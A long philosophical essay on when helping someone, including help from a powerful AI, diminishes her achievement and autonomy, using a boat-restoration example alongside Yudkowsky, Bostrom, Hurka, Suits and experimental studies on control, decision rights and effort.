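If we do weigh benefits, the benefactor can count the extra sailing and the free evenings, but not the boat itself. He could also have offered her the crew before sending it in. If she would have accepted, asking would have delayed the boat by perhaps a day. If she would have refused, everything she gained because he didn't ask is something she would have turned down. Only a very large benefit could justify giving her help she would have refused, and getting a boat two years early isn't large enough.

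The benefactor has a stronger case for helping if he can't ask first. Suppose Mara is eighty and unconscious in hospital in April, and the doctors expect her to wake in June with one good summer left. If he waits for her permission, the crew he can hire will not finish before autumn. He has to act on his best guess about what she would say, and he might reasonably send in the crew.

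## How much help leaves a result one's own

The benefactor's crew leaves Mara nothing to do, so it is easy to deny that she restored the boat. Most helpers do only part of a job. *Free to Optimize* gives an example where the helper does almost none of it. A very powerful AI predicts that if it leaves you alone, you will make $999,750. To make sure you have at least $1,000,000, it gives you $250, and you earn the rest as you would have anyway.

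Yudkowsky describes two views of how far you have lived by your own strength. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money. On the other, your effort made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing.

The two views differ over what would have happened if you had been idle. On the first view, the AI would still have handed over $250 and left, so you would have ended up with $250. On the second, the gift depends on what you do, because the AI chose the amount by predicting your actions and would have predicted your idleness too. Yudkowsky connects this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave an open one containing a thousand. The money is already there or not when you choose, but people who take only the closed box reason as if the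 prediction depended on their choice. The second view treats the AI's gift the same way.

The worry behind the second view is that the AI looked over the possible outcomes and picked one before you had a chance to. On this view, your million was not counterfactually dependent on what you did, meaning that you would have earned it even if you had acted differently. This worry doesn't rest on determinism. Even if physics determines everything, your decisions are part of physics, so they can still help to determine what you earn.

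### Floors and flat gifts

If an AI guarantees that you end up with at least a million dollars, it makes up the difference when you earn less. Until you earn a million yourself, each extra dollar you earn reduces the gift by a dollar and leaves your total unchanged. If the AI instead gives you a million dollars however much you earn, every dollar you earn adds to your total.

The table compares these policies with two others. In one, the AI gives you $250 regardless, and in the other, its goal is for you to end up with exactly $1,999,750.

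| You earn | $250 regardless | Guaranteed $1,000,000 | Flat $1,000,000 | Exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,250 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,999,750 |

If you earn $999,750, you can't tell the first two policies apart by what you receive, and you can't tell the last two apart either. To do so, you would have to know what you would have received if you had earned more or less.

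In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker for the second view accepts the surprising conclusion that an AI that gives you a flat million dollars interferes with your life less than one that gives you $250 to bring you up to its target. Yet you earned just under half of your total in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. So ranking the two gifts by the share you contributed can give the opposite order from ranking them by the difference your work made.

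The other speaker finds this a bit scary. Two AIs could give you the same sum, and you could do the same work and end up equally rich, but you would object to one of them because of how it reached its decision. It is hard to help someone whose welfare depends on the details of the helper's reasoning. The first speaker replies that people are allowed to care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Besides, an AI that was not topping you up to a target would be unlikely to have given you exactly $250.

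One commenter on the essay suggested a simpler test, which is to ignore the AI's reasoning and ask what it would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. Another added that outcomes should differ in proportion to how much your actions differ. This test gives the same results as the second view for all four policies, but it doesn't distinguish between two helpers who reason differently yet would act alike in every case.

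The test also allows for degrees. If the AI made up half of any shortfall, each extra dollar you earned below the target would raise your income by fifty cents. If it matched your earnings, each dollar you earned would raise your income by two dollars, so your income would depend more on your work than it would without help. Public benefits differ in the same way. A benefit that tops everyone up to a minimum is a floor, while the unconditional income one commenter proposed is a flat gift.

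A further comment is that even with a guaranteed floor, your future depends heavily on what you do. You end up with the same fortune either way, but if you work, you earn nearly all of it yourself, and if you don't, the AI provides it and you live in idleness.

Suppose the benefactor has decided that Mara's boat will be restored in two years, and keeps a crew ready to finish whatever she hasn't done by then. She works as she always meant to and never needs them. Whether she restored the boat herself still depended on her, and it would be odd to deny that she did. But she lost control over whether it got finished at all, because the crew would have finished it even if she had decided in the second winter to leave it as a hull.

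Similarly, if the secret helper corrected one badly cut plank because he happened to notice it, Mara could still have built a bad boat. But if he would have corrected any plank she cut badly, she couldn't have, and she can learn very little about her joinery from the soundness of the hull.

### Scoring what is left

When someone else does part of the work, we can't tell how much of the achievement is still Mara's from how far the outcome depended on her. Measuring her share by evenings worked would treat an evening spent fairing the hull the same as one spent sanding a locker door.

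*Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Hurka and Tasioulas on why games are worth playing, includes Hurka's method for scoring achievements by their structure. A goal that a person reaches other than by luck scores one point, plus one for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals score 7 in total, but they score 17 if four of them are means to two others and those two are means to the last. Hurka calls this kind of model artificial but illustrative.

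Suppose Mara's final goal is the restored boat. It needs a hull, which requires frames and planks, and a rig, which requires a mast and sails. If we count only the goals she reaches herself, her score depends on the kind of help she gets.

| What the crew does | Mara's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| Makes the mast | 14 |
| Makes the mast and sails and sets up the rig | 9 |
| Puts the finished hull and rig together | 10 |
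| Everything | 0 |

Making the mast and putting the boat together are each one of seven tasks, but Mara loses 3 units for the first and 7 for the second. That fits the common feeling that it is worse to have someone else put in the last piece of a jigsaw than the first. Keller's measure, by contrast, would deduct little for a last step that took one evening.

The scores depend on how finely we divide the work, and we could as easily list three hundred tasks as seven. They also give Mara no credit for a goal she and the crew reach together. The model is more useful for distinguishing help she asks for from help she doesn't. If she chooses a mast-maker, gives him the dimensions and pays him, getting a mast is still something she achieved as a means to the rig. She would also understand how her own actions led to the boat, as Bradford requires. An architect can likewise call a house her own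 work without having laid a brick. But if the benefactor has a mast delivered overnight, getting it isn't something Mara achieved.

### Help that a person can count on

The trust fund in Yudkowsky's essay is a flat gift. Every dollar the children earn comes on top of the hundred million, so the fund fully meets the commenters' test. Some of the children still stop trying, because an extra dollar matters so little to them. So even the policy that best preserves the connection between work and income can take away the motive to work.

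A floor, meaning guaranteed help after failure, can do both kinds of damage. In the earlier model, success without help was worth 16 to Mara, 10 for the boat and 6 for having restored it herself. If a crew will finish the boat when she fails, she gets a boat either way and stands to lose only the 6. The woman who doesn't mind who does the work stood to lose 10 without the crew, and with it she stands to lose nothing. So reliable help weakens effort most in people who have no wish to do the thing themselves.

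Mara would keep some motive, but perhaps not enough. Keeping a crew in reserve came out ahead of sending it in at once, by 11.2 to 10, because we assumed that she would work as hard as ever. In general, a reserve crew is worth 7 + 6p to her, where p is her chance of finishing the boat herself. If she grows careless and p falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the advantage disappears. If it falls below 0.2, she would have done better with no crew at all, since working alone was worth 8.2. (These figures leave out the effort she saves by slacking, which would reduce the loss.)

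The benefactor might try to avoid this by saying he won't help and then helping anyway. Yudkowsky says this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive chairs of the Federal Reserve. He thinks a far more intelligent helper might succeed, but that people may want to direct their own lives, not merely believe they do. He is also wary of changing people so that they don't relax when they expect help, and would rather start by changing their surroundings.

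One commenter expected to lose all motivation to work if he knew that someone had made the rules easier. He also thought that a good parent helps by setting a child challenges hard enough to be interesting but not so hard that the child is certain to fail. Another was about 99 per cent certain that he preferred fixed rules, such as a set amount a week for a set number of weeks, to an official who decided how much he deserved or tried to improve him. People can plan around fixed rules, which is also the appeal of helping them by improving the rules they all live under.

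### Lessons and half-built hulls

A parent who sets challenges is trying to build the child's ability. The benefactor could build Mara's ability by paying for lessons, and he could compare that with paying a crew to do half the restoration and leave.

Suppose the whole job would take her 400 evenings, and the crew saves her 200. Lessons that make her a quarter faster cut the job to 320 evenings, which saves her 80. If this is the only boat she ever restores, the crew saves her more time. But the lessons save her another 80 evenings on each later boat of the same size, so after three boats they have saved her 240, not counting the time she spent on the lessons.

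The gift of a crew adds a fixed amount to whatever she gets done, while the gift of lessons multiplies it. With the lessons, each evening she spends in the shed produces a quarter more than before, but if she never goes, they add nothing. So she can't rely on them in place of her own work, as she could with a reserve crew, and the boat depends on her at least as much as it did before.

A bandsaw also lets her get more done, but only while she has it. With lessons, she might come to rely on her teacher so much that she won't cut a joint unless he is watching, and at eighty she may not have enough time left to benefit from them. If achievement depends on effort, greater skill makes any given boat less of an achievement, though it also lets her take on a harder one.

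The distinction no longer holds if someone can be given a skill without learning it. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which technology is so capable that it no longer needs human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the book's examples include tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep and AI-directed brain editing that adds skills without study. Suppose the benefactor did this to Mara with her consent, and she woke with a master shipwright's skill. She would still have to restore the boat herself. But if she had also wanted to become a good joiner through practice, he would have completed that project for her. Ability is itself a result, so helping someone acquire it raises the same question as helping to restore a boat.

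### Help within reach

Suppose Mara refuses the crew and the benefactor accepts this, but he leaves his telephone number on the wall of the shed. She can call at any time and have the boat by morning. Unlike the crew that would have come after two years regardless, this one comes only if she calls, so she still controls what happens to the boat.

Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* argues that an option people don't want can often hurt them, although an ideally rational agent could ignore it without harm. He imagines a computer game with a corridor that bypasses all the enemies and supplies everything the player would have won by fighting them. Even a player determined never to use the corridor might enjoy the game less with it always in view.

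Commenters recognised this from real games. One plays the fantasy game *Skyrim* on a hard setting because he finds it more satisfying overall, but after every difficult battle he is tempted to turn the difficulty down. Another found *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* frustrating because players can crawl past almost every obstacle through the ventilation system. But a third enjoys a choice more when most of the alternatives are plainly bad, because he feels he has chosen well. The number on the wall might spoil Mara's wet evenings, or she might take some pride in not calling it.

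A person's work might be worth less once nobody needs it, regardless of how she feels about it. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that unnecessary effort could be the best thing in life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." As Hurka explains, a player has a goal describable without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. She follows rules that forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball by hand, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. Under this definition, a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game.

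By this definition, the benefactor's offer could turn Mara's restoration into a game even if she works exactly as before, because she now has a quicker way to get the boat and gives it up. She is playing, like the golfer, if she gives it up for the sake of restoring the boat by hand, but not if she does so because of a promise or because she hates to be indebted. Suits imagined a utopia where people have everything they need. One of them could order houses telepathically but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

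Hurka doesn't accept Suits's claim that playing games is the supreme good, but he thinks a good game is valuable for two reasons. It is difficult, and he regards difficult activities as good in themselves. Someone who plays for love of the game also values it for its difficulty, and Hurka holds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. On this account, the offer might improve Mara's evenings in one respect, because she has shown that she wants the difficulty. A woman with no other way of getting a boat may do equally difficult work while wishing it were easier.

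Hurka also thinks that something would be missing from Suits's utopia. In an example he takes from Parfit, a man spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his work was better in itself than if the city had been lost, partly because the result was good. If people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still do everything that farmers and doctors do today, but their work would lack the value of really feeding or curing anyone, because the same good could be had without it.

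Merely offering help can make a person's own work unnecessary, which is a serious drawback. If Mara would have called the benefactor had she not wanted to do the work, there would have been a boat either way, so her evenings lose whatever value they had from being necessary. They lose it as soon as he writes his number on the wall, even if she never calls. The loss is probably small for a pleasure boat, but it would be much larger for a parent who is proud to feed her family and then learns that someone else would gladly do it.

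The rest of the value doesn't depend on anyone needing the work. Tasioulas argues in his reply to Hurka that the main good in playing games is play itself, not achievement, and Mara can still play when a crew is on call. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the aesthetic qualities that players experience in their own striving. Hurka (2022) agrees that such experiences are worth having, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficulty does. On any of these accounts, most of what is good about Mara's evenings remains after the offer.

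Mara might also accept some help and still have the challenge she wanted. A colour-blind writer for the Prindle Institute (2026) observes that his condition may make beating a difficult video game more of an achievement, but it doesn't make playing the game more satisfying or meaningful. He asks whether designers should also make allowances for slower reflexes and a full-time job, and expects fans of the hardest games to say no. Reading glasses and a heater for the shed would remove obstacles Mara never set out to overcome. A shipwright who fitted the hardest planks would take away part of the challenge if she had wanted to fit those planks herself, and only she can decide whether she did.

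### Whether chosen effort is make-believe

Bostrom thinks that people in a world that didn't need their efforts could give themselves artificial purposes. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he explains that these goals would have to include limits on how people achieve them. Otherwise they could ask an AI for the result and have nothing to do. Mara's goal, for example, would be to have a boat that she restored without a crew.

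He then raises the objection that these purposes are fake. Nobody needs a ball to go into eighteen holes, whereas many things in today's world do need doing. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, has a nightmare on this theme. He dreams that everyone alive is really playing a game, and that whenever he convinces someone of this, the person ceases to exist.

The charge of make-believe is partly mistaken. Mara would be pretending if she told herself each evening that there would be no boat without her. If she knows about the crew and keeps working, she believes nothing false, and she can still split a plank. She wants a boat she restored, which the crew can't give her. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that people can already hire a helicopter to take them to the top of Everest. People don't think this makes climbing pointless, because they regard the helicopter as cheating.

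That reply won't satisfy people who want others to need them. Bostrom answers that some needs would remain because people care who does a thing. If A wants B's preferences satisfied, and B prefers that A do something himself, then A has a purpose that no machine can fulfil for him. Similarly, if a community wants to keep up a tradition, having robots perform the rituals might not count as continuing it. His interviewer adds that a couple might be disappointed if a friend had an AI write his speech for their wedding, however good it was.

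*Astral Codex Ten* criticizes some of this as gimmicky. In its example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will matter to somebody. The criticism is fair when people adopt a preference only to give someone else a purpose. If Mara's father said he would be miserable unless she fitted every plank herself, and she learned that he had said it to keep her busy, she could reasonably tell him to drop the preference. But if he had wanted for years to sail in a boat his daughter built, he didn't invent that wish for her benefit, and neither the crew nor the benefactor can satisfy it.

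Some philosophers would still want a person's effort to do more than satisfy people who care about effort. As Hammerton explains, Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and wholly redundant effort would seem to produce none. Bostrom answers that a person can also be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it. Hammerton finds this alternative plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

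Redundant effort may still produce something, though. When Mara launches her boat, she has made something valuable, even though the crew would have made it if she had asked. Whether she produced that value or only took the crew's place in producing it is much the same question as whether you earned 99.975 per cent of your million. She produced it if we consider what she actually did, but if we consider what would have happened otherwise, she added only the fact that she did it herself, which is worth something if she or her father cares.

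Some also doubt that chosen purposes would last. Christopher Yorke, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) reconstructs his argument, questions whether anyone could design games good enough to prevent boredom in Suits's utopia. *Astral Codex Ten* raises the concern that perfect prediction would ruin many sports. If a computer could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training plan exactly how much he would lift in two years, a competition would have little point. Mara's work might suffer similarly if the benefactor told her the date she would finish and which planks she would spoil, but he could keep the forecast to himself.

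Chosen effort is hardest to protect when its point is to do without a rescuer. Suppose Mara wants to sail across an ocean with nobody to save her. She would need the benefactor to promise beforehand that he won't come, because if she only sent him away, she could call him back in the first storm. Bostrom briefly mentions zones in which people could suspend utopia and face real danger. The *Astral Codex Ten* reviewer likes the idea but asks about a climber there who falls into a crevasse and shouts that he regrets his choice. The climber could have agreed on a safe word before he set out. The reviewer says it is a tough question whether the law should also allow zones without one.

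## What people choose and report when help is available

The 6 points that Mara gained by restoring the boat herself were invented, but economists have tried to measure something similar from real people's choices. No study seems to have offered amateur restorers a finished boat and counted how many refused. The nearest evidence comes from quizzes, delegation games, experiments with flat-pack boxes, and the diaries of people about to sit an exam. In most of these studies, the participants might have failed without help.

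### What people pay to rely on themselves

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of choices. Given the odds they stated, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had cared only about money. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected winnings to control the result themselves.

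Someone who overrates her own ability will also bet on herself, even if she only wants the money. In the working version of their paper (2012), Owens and colleagues explain how they separated the two motives. They showed 86 people, mostly students, twenty logic puzzles for fifteen seconds each. Half the puzzles came from the participant's own quiz and half from her partner's, and for each one she estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would solve it. She learned about the bets only afterwards. For each bet she saw two of her estimates, without the puzzles, and chose which one her $20 would depend on. If she had given herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 58 per cent, and she still bet on herself, she was giving up $1.60 in expected winnings by her own estimates.

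Few participants would pay much for control. When the two bets' chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet. The choices of 69 people were consistent with a stable price for control. By a cautious estimate, that price was zero for 45 of them, while six would have paid to avoid relying on themselves. The other 18 would have given up about $3 on average, out of a possible $20, to keep control. So the average premium comes from a minority who cared quite a lot about control. A preference theorist would expect people to differ like this, but it fits less well with the view that everyone has the same reason to want control.

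Another 22 people in the working version chose between the puzzles without first estimating any odds. They bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for those who had their estimates in front of them. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates kept people from expressing a real preference, because turning down money so openly is embarrassing. But the estimates might also have corrected a habit that people wouldn't defend once they saw how much money it cost them.

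People might also bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger and dislike the uncertainty. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants their partner's confidence and practice quiz result, and how many earlier participants had solved the puzzle. With this information, the extra bets on oneself almost disappeared when participants' choices were pooled, but the average price that individuals would pay for control did not fall. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to a few people who kept betting on their partners against their own estimates. That condition had only 26 people, so it is hard to be sure.

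Owens and colleagues say that money lost through overconfidence is easy to count as a loss of welfare, but that money given up for control may not be. A preference theorist would agree about control if participants wanted it for its own sake. A hedonist would want to know whether they enjoyed the session more, which their bets don't reveal. The experiment also differs from Mara's case because the bets were risky, and overall the bet people picked paid off only about 40 per cent of the time. Participants gave up 8 to 15 per cent for control, far less than the 60 per cent of the boat's value that Mara put on restoring it herself. But Mara had wanted to restore the boat since she was twelve, and few people have wanted to solve a particular logic puzzle for so long.

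### Keeping a decision that someone else could make

The benefactor took over Mara's decisions as well as her work. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from its results. One player, the principal, starts with the right to choose a project and can hand that right to another player, the agent. Whoever makes the decision also chooses how much effort to pay for, which sets the chance that the project succeeds. The principal states in advance the minimum effort the agent must put in for her to let him decide. If she chooses this minimum sensibly, she is indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over when the agent puts in exactly that much effort.

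The experimenters then turn her two options into ordinary lotteries, without telling her where they came from, and ask what sum of money she would accept in place of each. If the decision had no value of its own, the two sums should match.

*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives the example of a principal who can keep a decision or hand it to an agent. If she kept it, she would pay for a 50 per cent chance of success, which would give her an even chance of 195 or 75 points. She would hand it over if the agent paid for at least a 40 per cent chance, and at that minimum she would have a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and otherwise get 100. Suppose she is then offered the same odds and payoffs as two lotteries, with no decision attached, and values the first at 140 points and the second at 160. Her 40 per cent minimum implies that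 she found the two options equally good when the first included making the decision, so making it must have been worth 20 points to her.

Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their Swiss participants valued the decision itself, and the average value was 27 points. Other researchers have found the same. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, report that they confirmed the result for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". Their 2020 working version, which covers 210 participants, reports no significant difference in any comparison with the original individuals. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication and as a success. It omits Ferreira and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals.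 Of these, 89 per cent put a higher average value on the lotteries based on handing over the decision.

Ferreira and colleagues also studied why people hold on to decisions. Some of their principals faced a human agent, some a computer program, and some a program that decided on behalf of a human who did nothing. A principal who faced only a program and still kept the decision could not have been avoiding another person's interference or seeking power over anyone. The researchers called the remaining motive self-reliance, a desire to carry out one's own decision. They estimated the value of each motive in points.

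| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from another person's decisions | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only the figures for self-reliance are significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had expected all three motives to matter.

If Mara were like these principals, she would want to decide about her boat just as much when the alternative was a machine as when it was the benefactor. That fits the preference view better than the complaint that another person has taken over. But the principals in the experiment lost the decision only on terms they had set themselves, so nobody took over from them. Ferreira and colleagues also report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found the opposite about independence, with participants willing to pay to keep other people from affecting their earnings.

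Self-reliance is also measured as a residual, so any flaw in the method that made every principal look attached to her decisions would be counted as self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues checked several such explanations, including a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found that none explained the result. They still warn that the task is abstract and requires a lot of rationality from participants.

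Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people play the principal together, discussing their choices by text chat. On average, pairs valued the decision as much as individuals did, but pairs who communicated well often put no significant value on it, while pairs who quarrelled or barely spoke valued it about twice as much as individuals. Perhaps conflict makes people value the decision more, or perhaps people who value it more are harder to agree with. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the researchers sorted the pairs by how their discussions had gone.

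Control can also be useful. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* reports that autonomy made people more productive, even apart from the benefit of choosing work that suited them. In *L'origine de l'objectif est-elle importante?*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2023) had 102 people partly dismantle sixty snowshoes each. Those who picked their own target time felt more autonomous and performed better than those who were given a target or had none, though they were no more engaged than those given a target. Both findings are consistent with the result view, because they give reasons to leave people in control that don't depend on control being good in itself. Participants did all the work in both experiments, so neither tested what happens when someone else finishes it.

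### Effort and what it seems to buy

If Mara finishes the boat, she will probably think more highly of it than a buyer would. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had 52 people either assemble a plain IKEA storage box or inspect an assembled one. The builders bid 78 cents on average for their box, and the inspectors bid 48. In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs and offered 23 cents for their own. People who had folded nothing offered 5 cents for the same clumsily folded animals and 27 cents for an expert's.

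The folders may have offered extra money because they had made the cranes themselves. But they also expected others to value the cranes as highly as they did. A stranger has no reason to care who folded a crane, so anyone who expects him to pay 23 cents for it must think it is better than it is. At least part of the effect therefore looks like a mistake about the product, which supports those on the result view who suspect that our esteem for effort is an illusion.

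Other results fit the achievement view better. When people built a Lego model and then took it apart, the effect disappeared. In a further experiment, with 39 people, those who finished assembling a box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. Effort seems to add much value only when it succeeds, which von Kriegstein thought perfectionists had trouble explaining. But an unfinished box is worth less to anyone, so achievement doesn't explain the whole gap.

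The effect seems fairly robust. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found it in five- and six-year-olds, though not in younger children. But Norton and colleagues assigned participants to build or inspect, so the bids show what a box is worth to someone who has built it, but not whether she would have turned down an offer to have it built for her. Customers who pay a delivery crew to put up a wardrobe may know that they would have been prouder of it if they had built it themselves.

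An older experiment suggests that suffering can improve a person's opinion of what she suffered for. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 women students for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter before they could join. Others read milder words or nothing. All of them then heard a recording of the group having a deliberately dull conversation about the sexual behaviour of lower animals. The women with the most embarrassing initiation liked the conversation and the speakers best. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) used electric shocks instead of obscene words and got a similar result.

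The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which the women could relieve by deciding that the group was worth joining. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic test of this theory, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, in 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants. They did not find that people changed their minds more when they had been free to refuse. The study didn't test initiations, but its result is a reason to be cautious about the explanation.

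The women in Aronson and Mills's experiment overrated the group, but someone can agree with Portmore about sacrifice without overrating anything, and can see clearly that her boat leaks. So the experiment gives some reason to suspect that people who agree with him are consoling themselves, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews research on effort in psychology, economics and neuroscience, and concludes that people both avoid effort and value it. Much of the research supports the economist's assumption that effort makes an option less attractive, since people and other animals usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward. Yet they also value rewards more after working for them, and people sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as mountaineers do.

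Animal studies make self-justification less likely to be the full explanation. Kacelnik and Marsh (2002) trained starlings to get food after either a few short flights or many, with a different colour marking each. When the birds could later choose between the colours without having to fly, most preferred the one that had followed the harder work. Starlings presumably don't need to justify their effort to themselves. Food may seem better after hard work because the bird is in a worse state when it gets the food. If the same is true of Mara, her pleasure in the finished boat depends partly on how tired she is, and a hedonist can count that pleasure without granting any value to achievement.

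We also can't tell from the review how common Mara's attitude is. The same person can prefer easy routes and like hard-won rewards. Such a person would accept the crew's help tonight even though she would have loved the boat more if they had never come.

### How people react to being helped

People don't always like being helped, even when the help works. In *Recipient Reactions to Aid*, a review of the research, Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna (1982) proposed that a person can take help as a sign that somebody cares about her, and also as a sign that she is inferior and dependent. If the help mainly threatens her self-esteem, she is likely to feel worse, think less of the helper, and try harder to manage without him. The threat tends to be greater when the task reflects on abilities that matter to her. On this account, Mara would mind a crew in her shed much more than one in her kitchen.

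Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, cite experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people were less likely to accept help that came with restrictions, less likely to return the favour, and more likely to resent both the help and the donor. They also describe Arie Nadler's distinction between giving someone the full solution to a problem and giving them the tools to solve it themselves. Nadler argues that high-status groups offer full solutions to low-status groups to keep them dependent.

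Most of this research supports the hedonist's advice to ask before sending a crew, since it concerns hurt feelings. It also gives some support to the objection to paternalism, because people seem to react to what help implies about them as well as to what they receive. But the typical recipient in these studies was struggling, and help confirms to a struggling person that she is failing. Mara wasn't struggling, so the benefactor could truthfully tell her he only wanted to save her time. The research doesn't show whether that would make his help less threatening or more baffling.

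If help hurts because people notice it, helping them secretly might avoid the harm. In *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (2000), Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler studied 68 couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination, which lawyers must pass to practise. Both partners kept daily diaries for about a month. Examinees were less depressed when their partners reported giving support that the examinees had not reported receiving. Support that the examinees did report receiving brought no such benefit and tended to go with a worse mood.

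Diary studies leave it unclear whether obvious support makes people feel worse, because partners may give more of it on bad days. Bolger and Amarel (2007) therefore ran experiments with students who expected to give a speech. A fellow student secretly working with the researchers either gave them advice directly or included the same advice in a question to the experimenter. The indirect advice kept them calmer. Overall, decent evidence suggests that unnoticed support can feel better than open support.

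This supports what the hedonist said about secret help, at least over a few weeks. But the secret helper may still have harmed Mara, since the achievement view is consistent with her feeling fine. The help was also of a different kind. A partner who quietly does the washing-up or keeps the children out of the study hasn't answered any exam questions, so an examinee who passes can correctly think "I did it".

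Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013) come closer to the present question, because they filmed 61 couples discussing one partner's personal goal. Open emotional support helped people who were upset during the discussion, but it had drawbacks for those who weren't. Subtle emotional support made no difference at the time, but the people who received it made more progress towards their goals later. An achievement theorist could readily recommend such help, since it leaves the person to do the work. If Mara is cheerful, her father might do better to ask about the keel over dinner than to tell her to believe in herself.

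### What helpers choose for other people

The benefactor may sincerely think Mara will be pleased. Schroeder and colleagues ran nine experiments on why people give others a kind of help they would oppose for themselves. They call help "paternalistic" if it restricts the recipient's choices. For example, a gift of food is more restrictive than cash, and a ban on large sugary drinks is more restrictive than a calorie label. This definition is broader than Dworkin's and Shiffrin's, because a gift of food can count as paternalistic whatever the donor's reasons and even if the recipient asked for it.

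Participants thought restrictive help would work better on other adults than on themselves, which Schroeder and colleagues interpret as treating other adults more like children. Their explanation is that we experience our own thinking directly but have to infer other people's, so other minds seem less capable than our own. Participants also judged restrictive help more effective for people who seemed less mentally capable, and chose it more often for people whom the researchers had described as incompetent.

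Participants also judged people's ability by the help they saw them receive, rating those given restrictive help as less capable than those given help with fewer restrictions. So the neighbours may think less of Mara after the crew's visit, even if she could have finished in two years. On almost any view, this would be a drawback of the help if she found out and minded.

People's opinions about restrictions on themselves can change. In one experiment, researchers asked people about anti-obesity policies either the day before Thanksgiving, an American holiday known for its large dinners, or the day after. Those who answered the day after, having just had evidence of their own weakness, thought restrictive policies would work better on them. Conly would welcome this finding, but it does little to support the benefactor, because Mara has done nothing to suggest that she can't run her own project.

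The experiments mainly asked how effective help would be, not who would welcome it. A person could think a ban would work on her and still resent it. The self-other gap also doesn't by itself show which judgement is wrong, since the helpers may underrate other people or the helped may overrate themselves. But not everyone can be more capable than most other people, so at least some participants must have misjudged themselves or others.

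Helpers may also care about other people's freedom. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options that others might have. The participants had nothing at stake. An overwhelming majority put some value on freedom for its own sake, and the result was very similar across countries. However, participants were judging how much choice others should have in policies, and none was preparing to help someone personally. People may find it easier to respect someone's options when they have no plan for that person.

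The two findings suggest that the benefactor would probably be misjudging Mara's competence, or how much she wants to do the work, rather than believing that her freedom is worthless. If so, he could correct much of the mistake by asking himself whether he would want a stranger to finish his own favourite project overnight. He would still have to ask her, because he might be delighted by help that she would not want.

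### When a machine does part of the work

Many people now have software that can do part of their work in seconds. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* connects reluctance to use such help with a wish to be the author of a result. It cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that participants were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. The size of the effect hardly mattered to them. This is odd if people care about their share of the work, as Keller does. The participants may have wanted only to feel involved, or to be able to correct an obvious error.

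Writing is different, since how much a person contributes does seem to matter. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had people write short stories by themselves or by giving instructions to an AI. Those who used the AI felt less ownership of their stories, but having to write longer instructions increased it. The benefit levelled off once the instructions were about three quarters as long as the story. Comments from people who wrote longer instructions suggest that they had put more thought into the plot. But writing instructions that long may remove much of the reason for using the AI.

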